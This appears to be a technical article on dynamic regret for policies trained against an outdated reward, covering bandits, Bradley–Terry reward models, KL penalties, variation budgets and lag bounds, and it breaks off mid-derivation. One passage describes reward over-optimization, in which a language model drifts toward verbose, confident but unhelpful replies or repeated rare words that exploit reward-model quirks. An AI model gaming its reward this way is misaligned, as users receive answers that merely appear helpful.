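# Dynamic regret of policies optimized against an outdated reward

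## Policies, reward estimates and the ways an estimate becomes outdated

Dynamic regret is the total reward a decision-maker loses over a period compared with taking the best action at each moment. Researchers use it for problems in which the value of the actions changes during that period. For example, a firm sets prices for customers whose demand changes, a website recommends articles to readers whose tastes shift, and a company trains a chatbot on people's judgments of its replies and then keeps it in service for a year. Each of them relies on an estimate of what people wanted at an earlier date.

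Most of the theory comes from the study of repeated choice under uncertainty. It bounds the possible loss in terms of a variation budget, a cap on how much the rewards may change in total. The methods now used to train language models come from a neighboring field, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Researchers developed that field on the assumption that rewards are stable, but Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that human preferences violate this assumption.

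### Actions, rewards and policies

An action is anything the decision-maker can choose, such as a price, an advertisement or a reply to a question. A reward is a number that measures how well the choice turned out. Single rewards are noisy because two people may like the same reply to different degrees, so the theory uses averages. The true average reward of action $a$ at time $t$ is $r_t(a)$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

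A policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives each one a probability based on the current situation, called the state. Lambert's simplest case is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. "Turn the heater on below 70°F" is a policy, and so is choosing on or off by coin flip. Because a policy may mix actions, its value at time $t$ is a weighted average, $\sum_a \pi(a)\, r_t(a)$, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$.

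The simplest setting for studying policies is the bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and pulls one arm per round. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is named after the machines' nickname, which they earned by taking the player's money. The gambler sees the payout of the chosen arm and learns nothing about the others. This creates a tension between exploring (trying arms to learn about them) and exploiting (pulling the arm that looks best so far).

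Changing payouts create a further difficulty, which *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) describes as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Averaging over many past pulls reduces noise, but the older pulls may reflect a payout rate that no longer holds. Averaging over only recent pulls gives a more current but noisier estimate. An arm that nobody has pulled for a while may also have become the best one without any record of the change.

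In many practical problems, the decision-maker sees a context before choosing, such as the web page on which an advertisement will appear or the medical history of the next patient in a trial. Murphy counts these problems as bandits too, as long as the action does not affect which context arrives next. If it does, the problem becomes a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and moves the decision-maker to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The thermostat is an example, because heating the room now changes the temperature from which the next decision starts. A good policy in such a process may accept a poor reward today to reach a state with better rewards later, which never makes sense in a bandit whose payouts are already known.

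Language-model training mostly uses the simpler model, the contextual bandit. The prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model answered. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, notes that many methods treat the task as a contextual bandit for this reason. But if long answers accustom readers to long answers, current replies change later rewards, and only the Markov decision process can represent that effect.

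### Estimating a reward from comparisons

No instrument measures the reward of a reply. Asking people for a score is possible, but the more common practice is to show them two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these choices into scores. It supposes that each reply has a hidden score and that the chance of reply $i$ beating reply $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

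$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. When the scores differ by 1, people choose the higher-scoring reply in about 73% of comparisons, and when they differ by 2, in about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable.

For language models, the scores come from a reward model. Engineers take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network until its scores fit the comparisons. The reward model can then score replies that nobody has compared. OpenAI built the reward model for InstructGPT, whose training method many later models followed, from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert.

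Comparison data determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level, because adding the same number to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged. This doesn't affect a policy's loss, which is the comparator's average reward minus the policy's. The probabilities in each average sum to one, so a constant added to every reward cancels. The fitted scores can be any real number, so putting them on a scale from 0 to 1 requires rescaling.

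The formula also doesn't include the date of each comparison, so one from March and one from October count as equal evidence about a single fixed score. If tastes changed between the two months, the fitted score is a blend that may not match tastes in either month.

### Training a policy against the estimate

Training starts from a reference policy, usually a model that has learned from worked examples to follow instructions. An algorithm then samples replies, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

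The reward model is a stand-in for what people want, and Liu and colleagues warn that, if optimization is left unchecked, a policy can drift toward replies that exploit the model's weaknesses. Lambert gives the examples of verbose answers that sound confident without helping, and rare words repeated because a quirk of the reward model favors them. This is called over-optimization, where continuing to optimize an estimated reward lowers the true one.

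The usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Its size depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one samples replies from the new policy, divides each reply's probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when the new policy often gives replies that the reference almost never would. Lambert reports that most implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty.

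A weight on the penalty sets the balance between estimated reward and closeness to the reference. Optimization strength, written $\eta$ (eta), is the inverse of that weight, so a light penalty means strong optimization. At strength zero the policy stays at the reference, and at infinite strength it always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. In between, the policy that best trades reward against penalty shifts the reference's probabilities toward actions with higher scores, and the shift grows with the strength. If the reference gives two replies equally often and the estimate scores one of them one point higher, the best policy gives that reply about 73% of the time at strength 1 and more than 99% at strength 5. Only the product of strength and score matters, so halving every score has the same effect as halving the strength. Real training algorithms only approximate this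 policy.

Liu and colleagues write the true value of a reply as the learned reward plus an error, and ask what happens when optimization selects replies where the error is large. An outdated reward, one that was correct at an earlier date and is still in use, is a special case. Its error is zero at that date and appears later because people change, so collecting more comparisons from the old date would not reduce it.

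### Where the lag comes from

Let the lag $L$ be the number of steps between the date a reward estimate describes and the date the policy acts on it. For a deployed language model, the lag is the sum of the age of the data when training starts, the duration of training, and the time since release.

The age of the data depends partly on how companies buy it. Lambert describes vendors of human comparisons who schedule their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a team that wants to collect later often cannot simply postpone. A typical contract delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, so the first batch is more than a month old when the last arrives. Researchers who reuse public data work with much older comparisons. Liu and colleagues' 2026 list of widely used datasets includes hh-rlhf, a collection of human comparisons from 2022.

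Training adds days or weeks to the lag. According to Lambert, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, took a couple of weeks to train after its initial learning from raw text, including about five days of final reinforcement learning. The team later continued its best run for another 21 days to produce an improved release. That extension used rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and these hardly become outdated. But a run of the same length against human preferences would add three weeks to the lag.

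Time in use is often the largest part of a reward estimate's age, and the only part that keeps growing after release. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes the stages Claude models pass through from active to retired, including a "legacy" stage in which a model remains available but receives no more updates. A model can also stay in use after retirement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and kept it available to paying subscribers after retiring it. Any preference data used to train it dates from before its release.

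As a hypothetical but plausible example, suppose the comparisons are 60 days old when training starts, training takes 14 days, and the model is then in service for a year. The lag is 74 days on the first day of service and 439 on the last. Faster training would barely reduce the lag on the last day, because training accounts for only 14 of the 439 days.

A developer can also run the whole cycle quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' interactions with the current version of its Composer model into reward signals, updates the weights, and releases a new version about every five hours. The newest part of the reward is then only hours old, although each update adjusts a network that older training has already shaped. Few developers have such steady feedback on the exact behavior they want to improve.

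The loss from using an old estimate depends on how far the rewards have moved since it was made, and whether they have moved enough to change which action is best. If people still want the same things after 439 days, the old estimate is as good as a new one.

### A running example

In this example, an assistant can answer each question either briefly or at length. Disagreement about length is realistic, since Lambert notes that average users often like longer, more complete answers but that not every user does. The numbers here are made up. Each step is one day, and the reward of an answer style is its average value to that day's users.

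On day 0, short answers have a reward of 0.7 and long answers 0.3. By day 1,000 these values have swapped, perhaps because people who once came for quick facts now come for help with research. The change can happen in two ways. In the even version, the rewards change at a constant rate, so that on day $t$ they are $0.7 - 0.0004t$ for short answers and $0.3 + 0.0004t$ for long ones. In the jump version, the rewards stay constant until day 500, when they swap all at once.

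| Day | Even change: short, long | Single jump: short, long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| 250 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.3 |
| 500 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 750 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |

Both versions start and end at the same values, and in both the short answer is best before day 500 and the long answer after it, but they differ in the timing of the change. Besbes and colleagues similarly contrast a fixed amount of change spread over the whole period with the same amount compressed into its first third. Their definition of a variation budget allows either.

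The example is designed to favor the assistant. Its estimate is exactly right for the day it describes, with no sampling noise and no errors for the policy to exploit. Tastes change independently of what the assistant does, so the problem remains a bandit. Any loss therefore comes from the age of the estimate and from how the policy uses it.

Suppose the developer trains the assistant on the rewards of day 0 and then deploys it without retraining. Its users may lose value over time compared with an assistant that always gives the currently best answer style, and the loss may depend on how hard the developer optimized. Strong optimization makes the assistant give short answers almost every time, which serves users well in the first months and badly in the last. Weak optimization keeps it closer to the reference policy, so it still gives some long answers. Whether the stronger policy loses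 more overall, and whether that extra loss is bounded, depends on how far the rewards move and on how the reference policy behaved.

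## Measuring how much a reward changes and what a policy loses

Bounding the loss from an outdated estimate requires one measure of how much the rewards change and another of how much value a policy loses. Researchers use several versions of each measure, and these can give very different values for the same history.

### The variation budget

At each step, Besbes and colleagues find the action whose average reward changed the most, and they add up these largest changes over the whole period. The variation budget $V_T$ is an upper limit on the total:

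$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_a |r_{t+1}(a) - r_t(a)| \le V_T.$$

Rises and falls both count, so a reward that climbs by 0.1 and then falls back uses up 0.2.

In the even version of the running example, both rewards change by 0.0004 a day, and 1,000 such changes add up to 0.4. In the jump version, the only change is 0.4, going into day 500. Both versions therefore need a budget of 0.4. The fall in one reward and the simultaneous rise in the other count only once, because the formula takes the largest change across actions at each step instead of adding them.

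Besbes and colleagues' own pair of examples has two arms and a budget of 3. In the slow pattern, the rewards follow opposite waves:

$$r_t(1) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \sin\left(\tfrac{3\pi t}{T}\right), \qquad r_t(2) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 \sin\left(\tfrac{3\pi t}{T}\right).$$

In the slow pattern, the sine passes through three half-waves over the whole period. Both rewards move 0.5 away from the middle and 0.5 back in each half-wave, so the total change is 3. In the compressed pattern, the rewards swing three times between 0 and 1 during the first third of the period and then stay constant, so the total is also 3. An estimate made halfway through the period stays correct to the end in the compressed pattern, but in the slow pattern it favors the wrong arm for the entire last third.

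A small budget can rule out any change in the best action. No action's reward can move by more than $V_T$ in total, so an action that starts more than $2V_T$ behind the best one can never overtake it. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) uses this fact in a learning method for rewards without noise. The learner tries each action once and permanently drops every action more than $2V_T$ below the best. In the running example, short answers start 0.4 ahead, so they would have stayed best throughout with any budget below 0.2.

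In a Markov decision process, both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states can drift. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, defines a separate budget for each. To combine them, it multiplies the transition budget by the number of steps in an episode, because landing in a different state affects all the rewards that follow.

### Other measures of change

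The simplest alternative is to count change points, the steps at which any action's reward changes. The jump version of the running example has one and the even version has 1,000, although the reward moves by the same total amount in both. Counting works well for abrupt events such as a competitor's launch but badly for gradual drift, because a change of one millionth counts as much as a complete reversal.

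In a linear bandit, each action has a vector of features, and a parameter vector representing people's tastes determines how much each feature adds to the reward. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, measure change by the parameter vector's path length, which is the total distance it travels. If every feature vector has length at most 1, no action's reward can change by more than the parameter vector moves. But the best available action can change at every step even if the parameter vector stays still, for example when a website has different advertisements to choose from at each visit.

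Another option is the path length of the best action. With a finite list of actions, this amounts to counting how often the best action switches. Jadbabaie, Rakhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Online Optimization*, give two examples in which this measure and the variation sum disagree:

- Two actions take turns being better by $1/T$. The best action switches at every step, but the variation sum stays close to 1 however long the period is. A policy that never switches loses only about 0.5 in total.
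- Both rewards swing up and down by 0.5 at every step, and one action is always 0.5 ahead. The best action never switches, but the variation sum grows by 0.5 per step.

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count only the changes that force a learner to start exploring again. An action becomes unsafe once its total shortfall from the best action over some stretch of $n$ steps reaches roughly $\sqrt{Kn}$, where $K$ is the number of actions. A significant shift occurs when every action has become unsafe since the last shift. Brief reversals don't count, so if two actions differ in reward by 0.1, a switch between them has to last about 200 steps to count.

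By this definition, each version of the running example has one significant shift, but the dates differ. In the jump version, short answers lose 0.4 a day after the jump and become unsafe within 12 days. In the even version, they lose almost nothing just after day 500, and the shift doesn't come until day 719.

The table applies these measures to histories of about 1,000 steps, with rounded variation sums.

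| History | Variation sum | Change points | Best-action switches | Significant shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, even change | 0.4 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Running example, single jump | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two actions alternate, 0.001 apart | 1 | 999 | 999 | 0 |
| Both rewards swing by 0.5 together | 500 | 999 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, object that environments with similar total variation can behave very differently. They add a measure of how quickly the rate of change itself changes. They also add a penalty for periods when the best two actions are nearly tied, because a small error can then flip the chosen action and make learning unstable. In a bandit, though, choosing the wrong one of two nearly tied actions loses little value.

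### Static and dynamic regret

Regret is the comparator's total reward minus the policy's. Static regret uses the single action with the highest total over the whole period, while dynamic regret uses the best action of each step. If $r_t(\pi_t)$ is the policy's average reward at step $t$, then

$$\text{static regret} = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_t),$$

$$\text{dynamic regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi_t).$$

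Dynamic regret is never negative and never smaller than static regret.

Dynamic regret can grow in proportion to time while static regret stays at zero. In the first 1,000 days of the jump version, an assistant that gives only short answers earns 0.7 a day for 500 days and 0.3 a day for the next 500, or 500 in total. An assistant that gives only long answers also earns 500, so the static regret is zero. A comparator that switches to long answers on day 500 earns 700, so the dynamic regret is 200. If the period were ten times as long, with the same swap halfway through, dynamic regret would be 2,000, but static regret would still be zero and the variation sum would still be 0.4.

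In the even version, the same assistant again has zero static regret, but its dynamic regret is only about 100 because the advantage of long answers grows gradually. The same policy can therefore have different dynamic regret under two reward histories with equal variation.

When the rewards change too erratically to follow, static regret is the more useful target. *A closer look at temporal variability in dynamic online learning* (Campolongo and Orabona, 2021) gives an example in which the better of two actions alternates at each step. If the better action earns 1 and the other earns 0, a learner that always repeats the last step's best action is wrong every time, while either fixed action earns $T/2$. Campolongo and Orabona also prove that repeating the last step's best action has dynamic regret of at most about $V_T$ if the learner sees every action's reward after each step. This bound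 is strong when the rewards drift slowly, but in the alternating example $V_T$ is about $T$, so it guarantees nothing useful.

### Changes that all actions share

Suppose an outage annoys users, and for a while they rate every answer 0.2 lower. The variation sum grows by 0.4, with 0.2 for the drop and 0.2 for the recovery, but the outage doesn't change the best action or any policy's regret. The largest-change measure overstates the problem in such cases.

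A sharper measure is the span, the largest change minus the smallest, with falls counted as negative. If $d_t(a) = r_{t+1}(a) - r_t(a)$ is the change in action $a$'s reward, then

$$\text{span}_t = \max_a d_t(a) - \min_a d_t(a).$$

The reward gap between any two actions $a$ and $b$ changes by $d_t(a) - d_t(b)$, which can't exceed the span. If all rewards change by the same amount, the span is zero.

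The span can be up to twice the largest change, because one reward may rise while another falls. This happens in the running example, where the spans add up to 0.8 and the lead of short answers goes from +0.4 to −0.4. The total span should therefore be compared with $2V_T$, which it never exceeds. It is much smaller than $2V_T$ when the rewards move together. In Jadbabaie and colleagues' example of two rewards that rise and fall together, the total span is zero while $2V_T$ is about 1,000.

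The span also suits rewards learned from comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model determines scores only up to an added constant, so the largest change between an old reward model and a new one depends partly on two arbitrary constants, which cancel in the span. For a language model, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because people compare replies to the same prompt, so one would compute the span for each prompt separately and take the largest.

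Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, use a closely related measure, the largest absolute change in any action's shortfall from the best action. It always lies between half the span and the full span. Let $m$ be the change in the best available reward, so that the shortfall of action $a$ changes by $m - d_t(a)$. Because $m$ lies between the smallest and largest $d_t(a)$, none of these changes can exceed the span in absolute value. The largest is exactly half the span when $m$ is midway between the smallest and largest $d_t(a)$, and greater otherwise.

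Min and Russo also simulated two arms whose rewards had a shared part and an individual part. In one run of 1,000 steps, the shared part fluctuated quickly and the individual parts slowly, and the best arm changed only five times. They then varied both speeds and averaged the regret of several learning algorithms over 1,000 runs. Regret depended on the speed of the individual parts but hardly at all on the speed of the shared part.

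### Objections to the dynamic comparator

One objection is that no real learner can match the comparator. In a bandit, the comparator needs only the current average reward of each action, not knowledge of the future, but even those averages may be impossible to learn in time. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Action B always gives 1 in its good state and 0 in its bad state. If a fair coin flip resets B's state at every step, past observations of B don't help predict its next reward, so the best a learner can do is always choose A, which averages 0.8 per step. The comparator chooses B when B is in its good state and A otherwise, which averages 0.9. Even an optimal learner therefore has a dynamic regret of 0.1 per step.

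The variation budget in this example depends on how we describe B's flips. If we count them as changes in B's average, the average changes by 1 in about half of the steps, so $V_T$ is about $T/2$, and a bound based on it allows a loss proportional to time. We could equally treat the flips as noise around a constant average of 0.5, and then both the variation and the optimal learner's regret would be zero. Liu and colleagues want a definition of stationarity that doesn't depend on this choice. They call a bandit stationary if the distribution of rewards from any sequence of actions is the same whichever steps the learner takes them on. The example is stationary under this definition.

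A weaker comparator can instead understate a learner's loss. Liu and colleagues also examine weak regret, which compares the learner with always choosing the action that has the best long-run average reward. If B's state rarely changes, a good learner can discover it and earn nearly 0.9 per step, giving a weak regret of about −0.1 per step. A learner with zero weak regret may therefore still be far from optimal.

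Unless the policy itself changes the rewards, the choice of comparator doesn't affect which of two policies has lower regret. For a given history of rewards, the comparator's total is the same whatever the policy does, so it cancels out of the difference between two policies' regrets. If strong optimization adds 50 to a policy's dynamic regret, it also adds 50 to its static regret.

Researchers who want an attainable target can use a comparator that switches less often. One of Min and Russo's comparators keeps its current action until that action falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the even version of the running example, it would switch from short to long answers on day 626 instead of just after day 500, and lose only 6.3 in total.

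A second objection is that a worst-case budget counts predictable changes. Suppose that users' tastes reverse every weekend, moving each reward by 0.4 and back. The variation sum grows by 0.8 a week, or about 42 a year, but a policy that accounts for the day of the week loses nothing. Min and Russo suggest treating such predictable differences as part of the context.

When a reward follows a trend, one can measure its change by counting only departures from a forecast. *Online Optimization in Dynamic Environments* (2013) does this by building a model of the expected movement into the learner, so that regret can grow more slowly than time even when the comparator moves a lot. In the even version of the running example, a forecast extending the previous day's trend would be exactly right from the second change onward. In the jump version, a forecast of no change would still miss by 0.4 on day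 500. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that knowing only the direction of change, in this case that rewards never rise, doesn't improve the rate at which the best achievable worst-case regret grows.

A third objection concerns learners that try to match the comparator by gathering information that soon goes out of date. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) illustrate this in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* with two coins that each pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and before each toss there is a 99% chance that a new coin of the same kind replaces it. The best plan is to toss only the first coin, which earns 99 cents a toss on average. Thompson sampling, a popular method that samples a plausible payout rate for each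 action from its current beliefs and picks the action with the highest rate, tosses the second coin almost half the time and earns at most 75 cents.

Dynamic regret still ranks the two plans correctly. The comparator earns 99.5 cents a step, so the regret per step is half a cent for the plan that sticks with the first coin and at least 24.5 cents for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling does worse because of how it explores, and Liu and colleagues' alternative gives less priority to information that won't last. A policy trained once and deployed unchanged doesn't explore, so exploration adds nothing to its dynamic regret.

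## The loss from acting on a reward that is L steps old

A policy that doesn't explore still loses value as its estimate of the reward ages. Suppose that at step $t$ the policy knows the exact rewards of step $t-L$ and takes the action that was best then. The lag drift $D$ is the largest change in any action's reward between those two steps. The bounds below on the loss for bandits follow directly from these definitions. A policy that follows the old reward only partly, because of a KL penalty, needs a separate analysis.

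### The loss at a single step

Let $a_{\text{old}}$ be the best action at the old date and $a_{\text{new}}$ the best action now. Adding and subtracting the old rewards of both actions splits the loss into three parts:

$$r_t(a_{\text{new}}) - r_t(a_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{r_t(a_{\text{new}}) - r_{t-L}(a_{\text{new}})}_{\text{rise of the new best}} + \underbrace{r_{t-L}(a_{\text{new}}) - r_{t-L}(a_{\text{old}})}_{\text{old difference}} + \underbrace{r_{t-L}(a_{\text{old}}) - r_t(a_{\text{old}})}_{\text{fall of the old best}}.$$

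The rise and the fall are each at most $D$, and the old difference can't be positive because $a_{\text{old}}$ had the highest reward at the time. The loss at step $t$ is therefore at most $2D$.

The loss can reach $2D$ if the old values were nearly equal. Suppose short and long answers were both worth about 0.5, with short answers slightly ahead. Short answers have since fallen to 0.3 and long answers have risen to 0.7. Then $D$ is 0.2, and a policy that still gives short answers loses 0.4.

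A tighter bound on the loss is the span of the change in reward between the two dates (the largest change across actions minus the smallest), because one action's rise plus another's fall can't exceed it. The loss is therefore zero if every action's reward has changed by the same amount.

For a language model, $D$ can differ from prompt to prompt. The policy's overall loss is the average of its losses on individual prompts, so it is at most twice the average $D$. If $D$ is 0.4 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest, this bound is 0.04, while the bound based on the largest $D$ is 0.8.

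If $a_{\text{old}}$ led every other action by more than $2D$ at the old date, it is still the best action now, so acting on the old reward causes no loss. This follows by the same reasoning as for the variation budget. Zhang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for Markov decision processes, where the best action's lead shrinks by at most $2\varepsilon$ if no action's long-run value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. They note that in a very large problem the smallest lead in any state may be close to zero because of states that hardly matter, and that one can restrict the condition to the states a policy visits.

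A developer can compute the lead from the old estimate but has to guess $D$. In both versions of the running example, the lead of short answers on day 0 keeps the day-0 policy from incurring a loss until day 500.

### Adding up the steps

Let $v_s$ be the largest change in any action's reward between steps $s$ and $s+1$, and let $D_t$ be the lag drift at step $t$. A reward can't move further over $L$ steps than the sum of its one-step changes, so

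$$D_t \le v_{t-L} + v_{t-L+1} + \dots + v_{t-1}.$$

Any one change $v_s$ appears in this sum only for steps $s+1$ to $s+L$, when the policy's estimate predates the change but the action comes after it. Summing over all steps therefore counts each change at most $L$ times. During the first $L$ steps the policy may have no estimate at all, and it can lose at most 1 per step. Together,

$$\text{dynamic regret} \le L + 2\sum_{t=L+1}^{T} D_t \le L + 2LV_T.$$

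The loss doesn't depend directly on the length of the period. If tastes change once and then settle, a policy with a constant lag loses reward for $L$ steps after the change and nothing afterwards.

Reward estimates also contain errors. If every estimate is within $e$ of the true reward at the old date, it is within $D+e$ of the current one, and the same argument gives a loss of at most $2D + 2e$. Over the whole period, the errors add $2eT$ to the bound, however short the lag is. With $e = 0.01$, this is 20 over 1,000 days. How small $e$ can be depends on how well a learner can estimate rewards from noisy feedback.

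Most developers replace a policy at intervals instead of at every step. If a new policy arrives every $M$ steps, trained on rewards that are $L$ steps old at its first step, those rewards are $L+M-1$ steps old by its last. A change in tastes can add to the loss until a policy trained on data from after the change arrives, which takes at most $L+M-1$ steps. The bound therefore becomes $2(L+M-1)V_T$ plus the loss before the first estimate takes effect.

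The loss of a policy that is never replaced has no such limit. Each change in the reward can add to the loss at every remaining step, so the bound is $2TV_T$, which grows in proportion to time even if the rewards stop changing. The actual loss can also grow in proportion to time. In the near-tie example, if the change comes on the first day, the frozen policy loses 0.4 a day from then on.

### The running example with a lag of 100 days

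Suppose the assistant always acts on rewards that are 100 days old, and uses the day-0 estimate for the first 100 days. The loss over those first 100 days is zero because short answers are still the best. With a budget of 0.4, the bound for the remaining days is $2 \times 100 \times 0.4 = 80$ in both versions.

In the even version, long answers become better just after day 500, but the assistant keeps giving short ones until day 600 because it relies on the old estimate. Over those 100 days, the advantage of long answers grows from 0 to 0.08, so the assistant loses an average of about 0.04 a day, or 4 in total. In the jump version, it also gives short answers for 100 days too long, but long answers are 0.4 better from the first day, so it loses 40.

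The tenfold difference comes from when the rewards move. In the even version, each reward moves by only 0.04 in 100 days, so the old estimate can favor the wrong style only when the two are within 0.08 of each other. Most of the budget goes to changes that happen while one style leads by more than that, and these cause no loss. In the jump version, the whole budget is used at once, and the assistant's style goes from well ahead to equally far behind.

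The ratio also depends on the lag. When the reward drifts evenly, a longer lag adds days of wrong answers and increases the loss on the last of them, so the total loss is about $0.0004L^2$. After a jump, a longer lag only adds days, so the total is $0.4L$.

| Age of the estimate | Loss, even change | Loss, single jump | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.04 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 days | 4 | 40 | 80 |
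| 200 days | 16 | 80 | 160 |
| Frozen on day 0 | 100 | 200 | 800 |

Halving the lag thus saves three quarters of the loss under even drift but only half of it after a jump.

The bound of 800 for the frozen policy is loose because it treats every change as if it had happened on the first day. Adding up $2D_t$ day by day gives about 400 in both versions, which is still two to four times the actual loss. The frozen policy's disadvantage is much larger over longer periods. If the rewards stayed at their day-1,000 values until day 10,000, its loss would grow to about 3,700 in the even version and 3,800 in the jump version, while the assistant with the 100-day lag would still have lost only 4 and 40.

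### How close the loss can come to the bound

When rewards reverse repeatedly, the loss can reach half the bound. Suppose the two answer styles swap their rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 every 100 days, and the assistant's lag is also 100 days. From day 100 on, its estimate comes from the previous period, so it chooses the worse style every day. Over 1,000 days there are nine swaps of 0.4 each, which makes the variation 3.6. The assistant loses 0.4 a day for 900 days, for a total of 360, which is half the bound of 720.

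An assistant that was never updated after day 0 would be wrong only in every other period and lose 200. An assistant that chose by coin flip would lose the same amount on average. When the time between reward reversals equals the lag, updating regularly can be worse than not updating at all.

A single change from a near tie can use up the full bound, but this can't happen many times in a row. Each time, the best available reward has to rise, and no reward can exceed 1. To make this precise, let $m_t$ be the best reward available at step $t$. The action that the policy takes was worth $m_{t-L}$ at the old date, so it is worth at least $m_{t-L} - D_t$ now, and

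$$\text{loss at step } t \le D_t + (m_t - m_{t-L}).$$

When we add up the steps, most of the terms in parentheses cancel, leaving the sum of the best rewards over the last $L$ steps minus the sum over the first $L$. This difference is at most $L$, so the loss after the first $L$ steps is at most $LV_T + L$, which is smaller than $2LV_T$ whenever the variation exceeds 1. In the example of repeated reversals, the best reward is always 0.7, so the terms in parentheses are zero and the bound is exactly 360.

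### Tasks in which actions affect later states

In a Markov decision process, a policy's value is the sum of its future rewards, with a reward $k$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^k$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If each reward is between 0 and 1, a policy's value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

Suppose the rewards drift by at most $D$ while the transition probabilities stay the same. Any given policy still visits the same states with the same probabilities, so its value changes by at most

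$$D + \gamma D + \gamma^2 D + \dots = \frac{D}{1-\gamma}.$$

Over the L steps, the value of the new optimal policy can rise by at most $D/(1-\gamma)$, and the value of the old optimal policy can fall by at most the same amount. The old policy therefore loses at most $2D/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the new one. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) prove this bound for every starting state and first action in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. Values can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the loss is at most $2D$ as a fraction of that maximum, as in a bandit.

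This bound depends on how far apart two rewards are, regardless of the time between them, so an old policy can become useful again if tastes return to where they were. Barreto and colleagues used this idea in a method for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The agent keeps its earlier policies, works out what each would earn under the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Apart from approximation errors, its loss depends on the distance between the new weights and the closest earlier ones. Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated four-room building with objects to collect, where the objects' rewards changed every 20,000 steps. Across 250 such tasks, its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing policies. Unlike a frozen policy, the method has to learn the new weights.

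Drifting transition probabilities can be much more expensive than drifting rewards. Suppose that, after each action, up to a share $p$ of the probability has moved to different states. A different next state can change all later rewards, which are worth up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and this can happen at every step. A given policy's value can then change by up to $\gamma p/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the bound on the old policy's loss becomes

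$$\frac{2D}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2\gamma p}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the multipliers are 20 for $D$ and 180 for $p$. Moving one percentage point of probability adds 1.8 to the bound, as much as a change of 0.09 in the rewards. Zhang and colleagues find the same powers of $1-\gamma$ in their bound on how fast the optimal values change. Their transition term also includes a constant for how sharply values differ between neighboring states, so the term is smaller if the process usually lands in a similar state.

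Transitions can also affect the immediate reward, as when a delivery pays only if the driver arrives on time. If traffic changes, the route's expected reward changes even though the payment stays the same. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the expected reward can drift at a rate equal to the sum of the rates for the transitions and the reward function. An estimate of $D$ based only on the payments would be too low in such a case.

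*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) proves that if rewards and transitions both drift at limited rates, a fixed policy's performance changes at most in proportion to the number of episodes elapsed. Applying this bound to both the old and the new optimal policy shows that the old one's loss in any episode is at most twice the bound, so its total loss grows no faster than the square of the time since training. The assumption of limited drift excludes sudden jumps, after which the loss per episode can reach its maximum immediately.

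Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss of a policy that stays fixed between updates, using separate variation budgets for rewards and transitions. At each step, they count all the change since the policy became fixed. A change at the start of a 30-step pause therefore counts 29 times and one near the end only once. For episodes of $H$ steps, they multiply the reward changes by

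$$\frac{2(1-\gamma^H)}{1-\gamma}.$$

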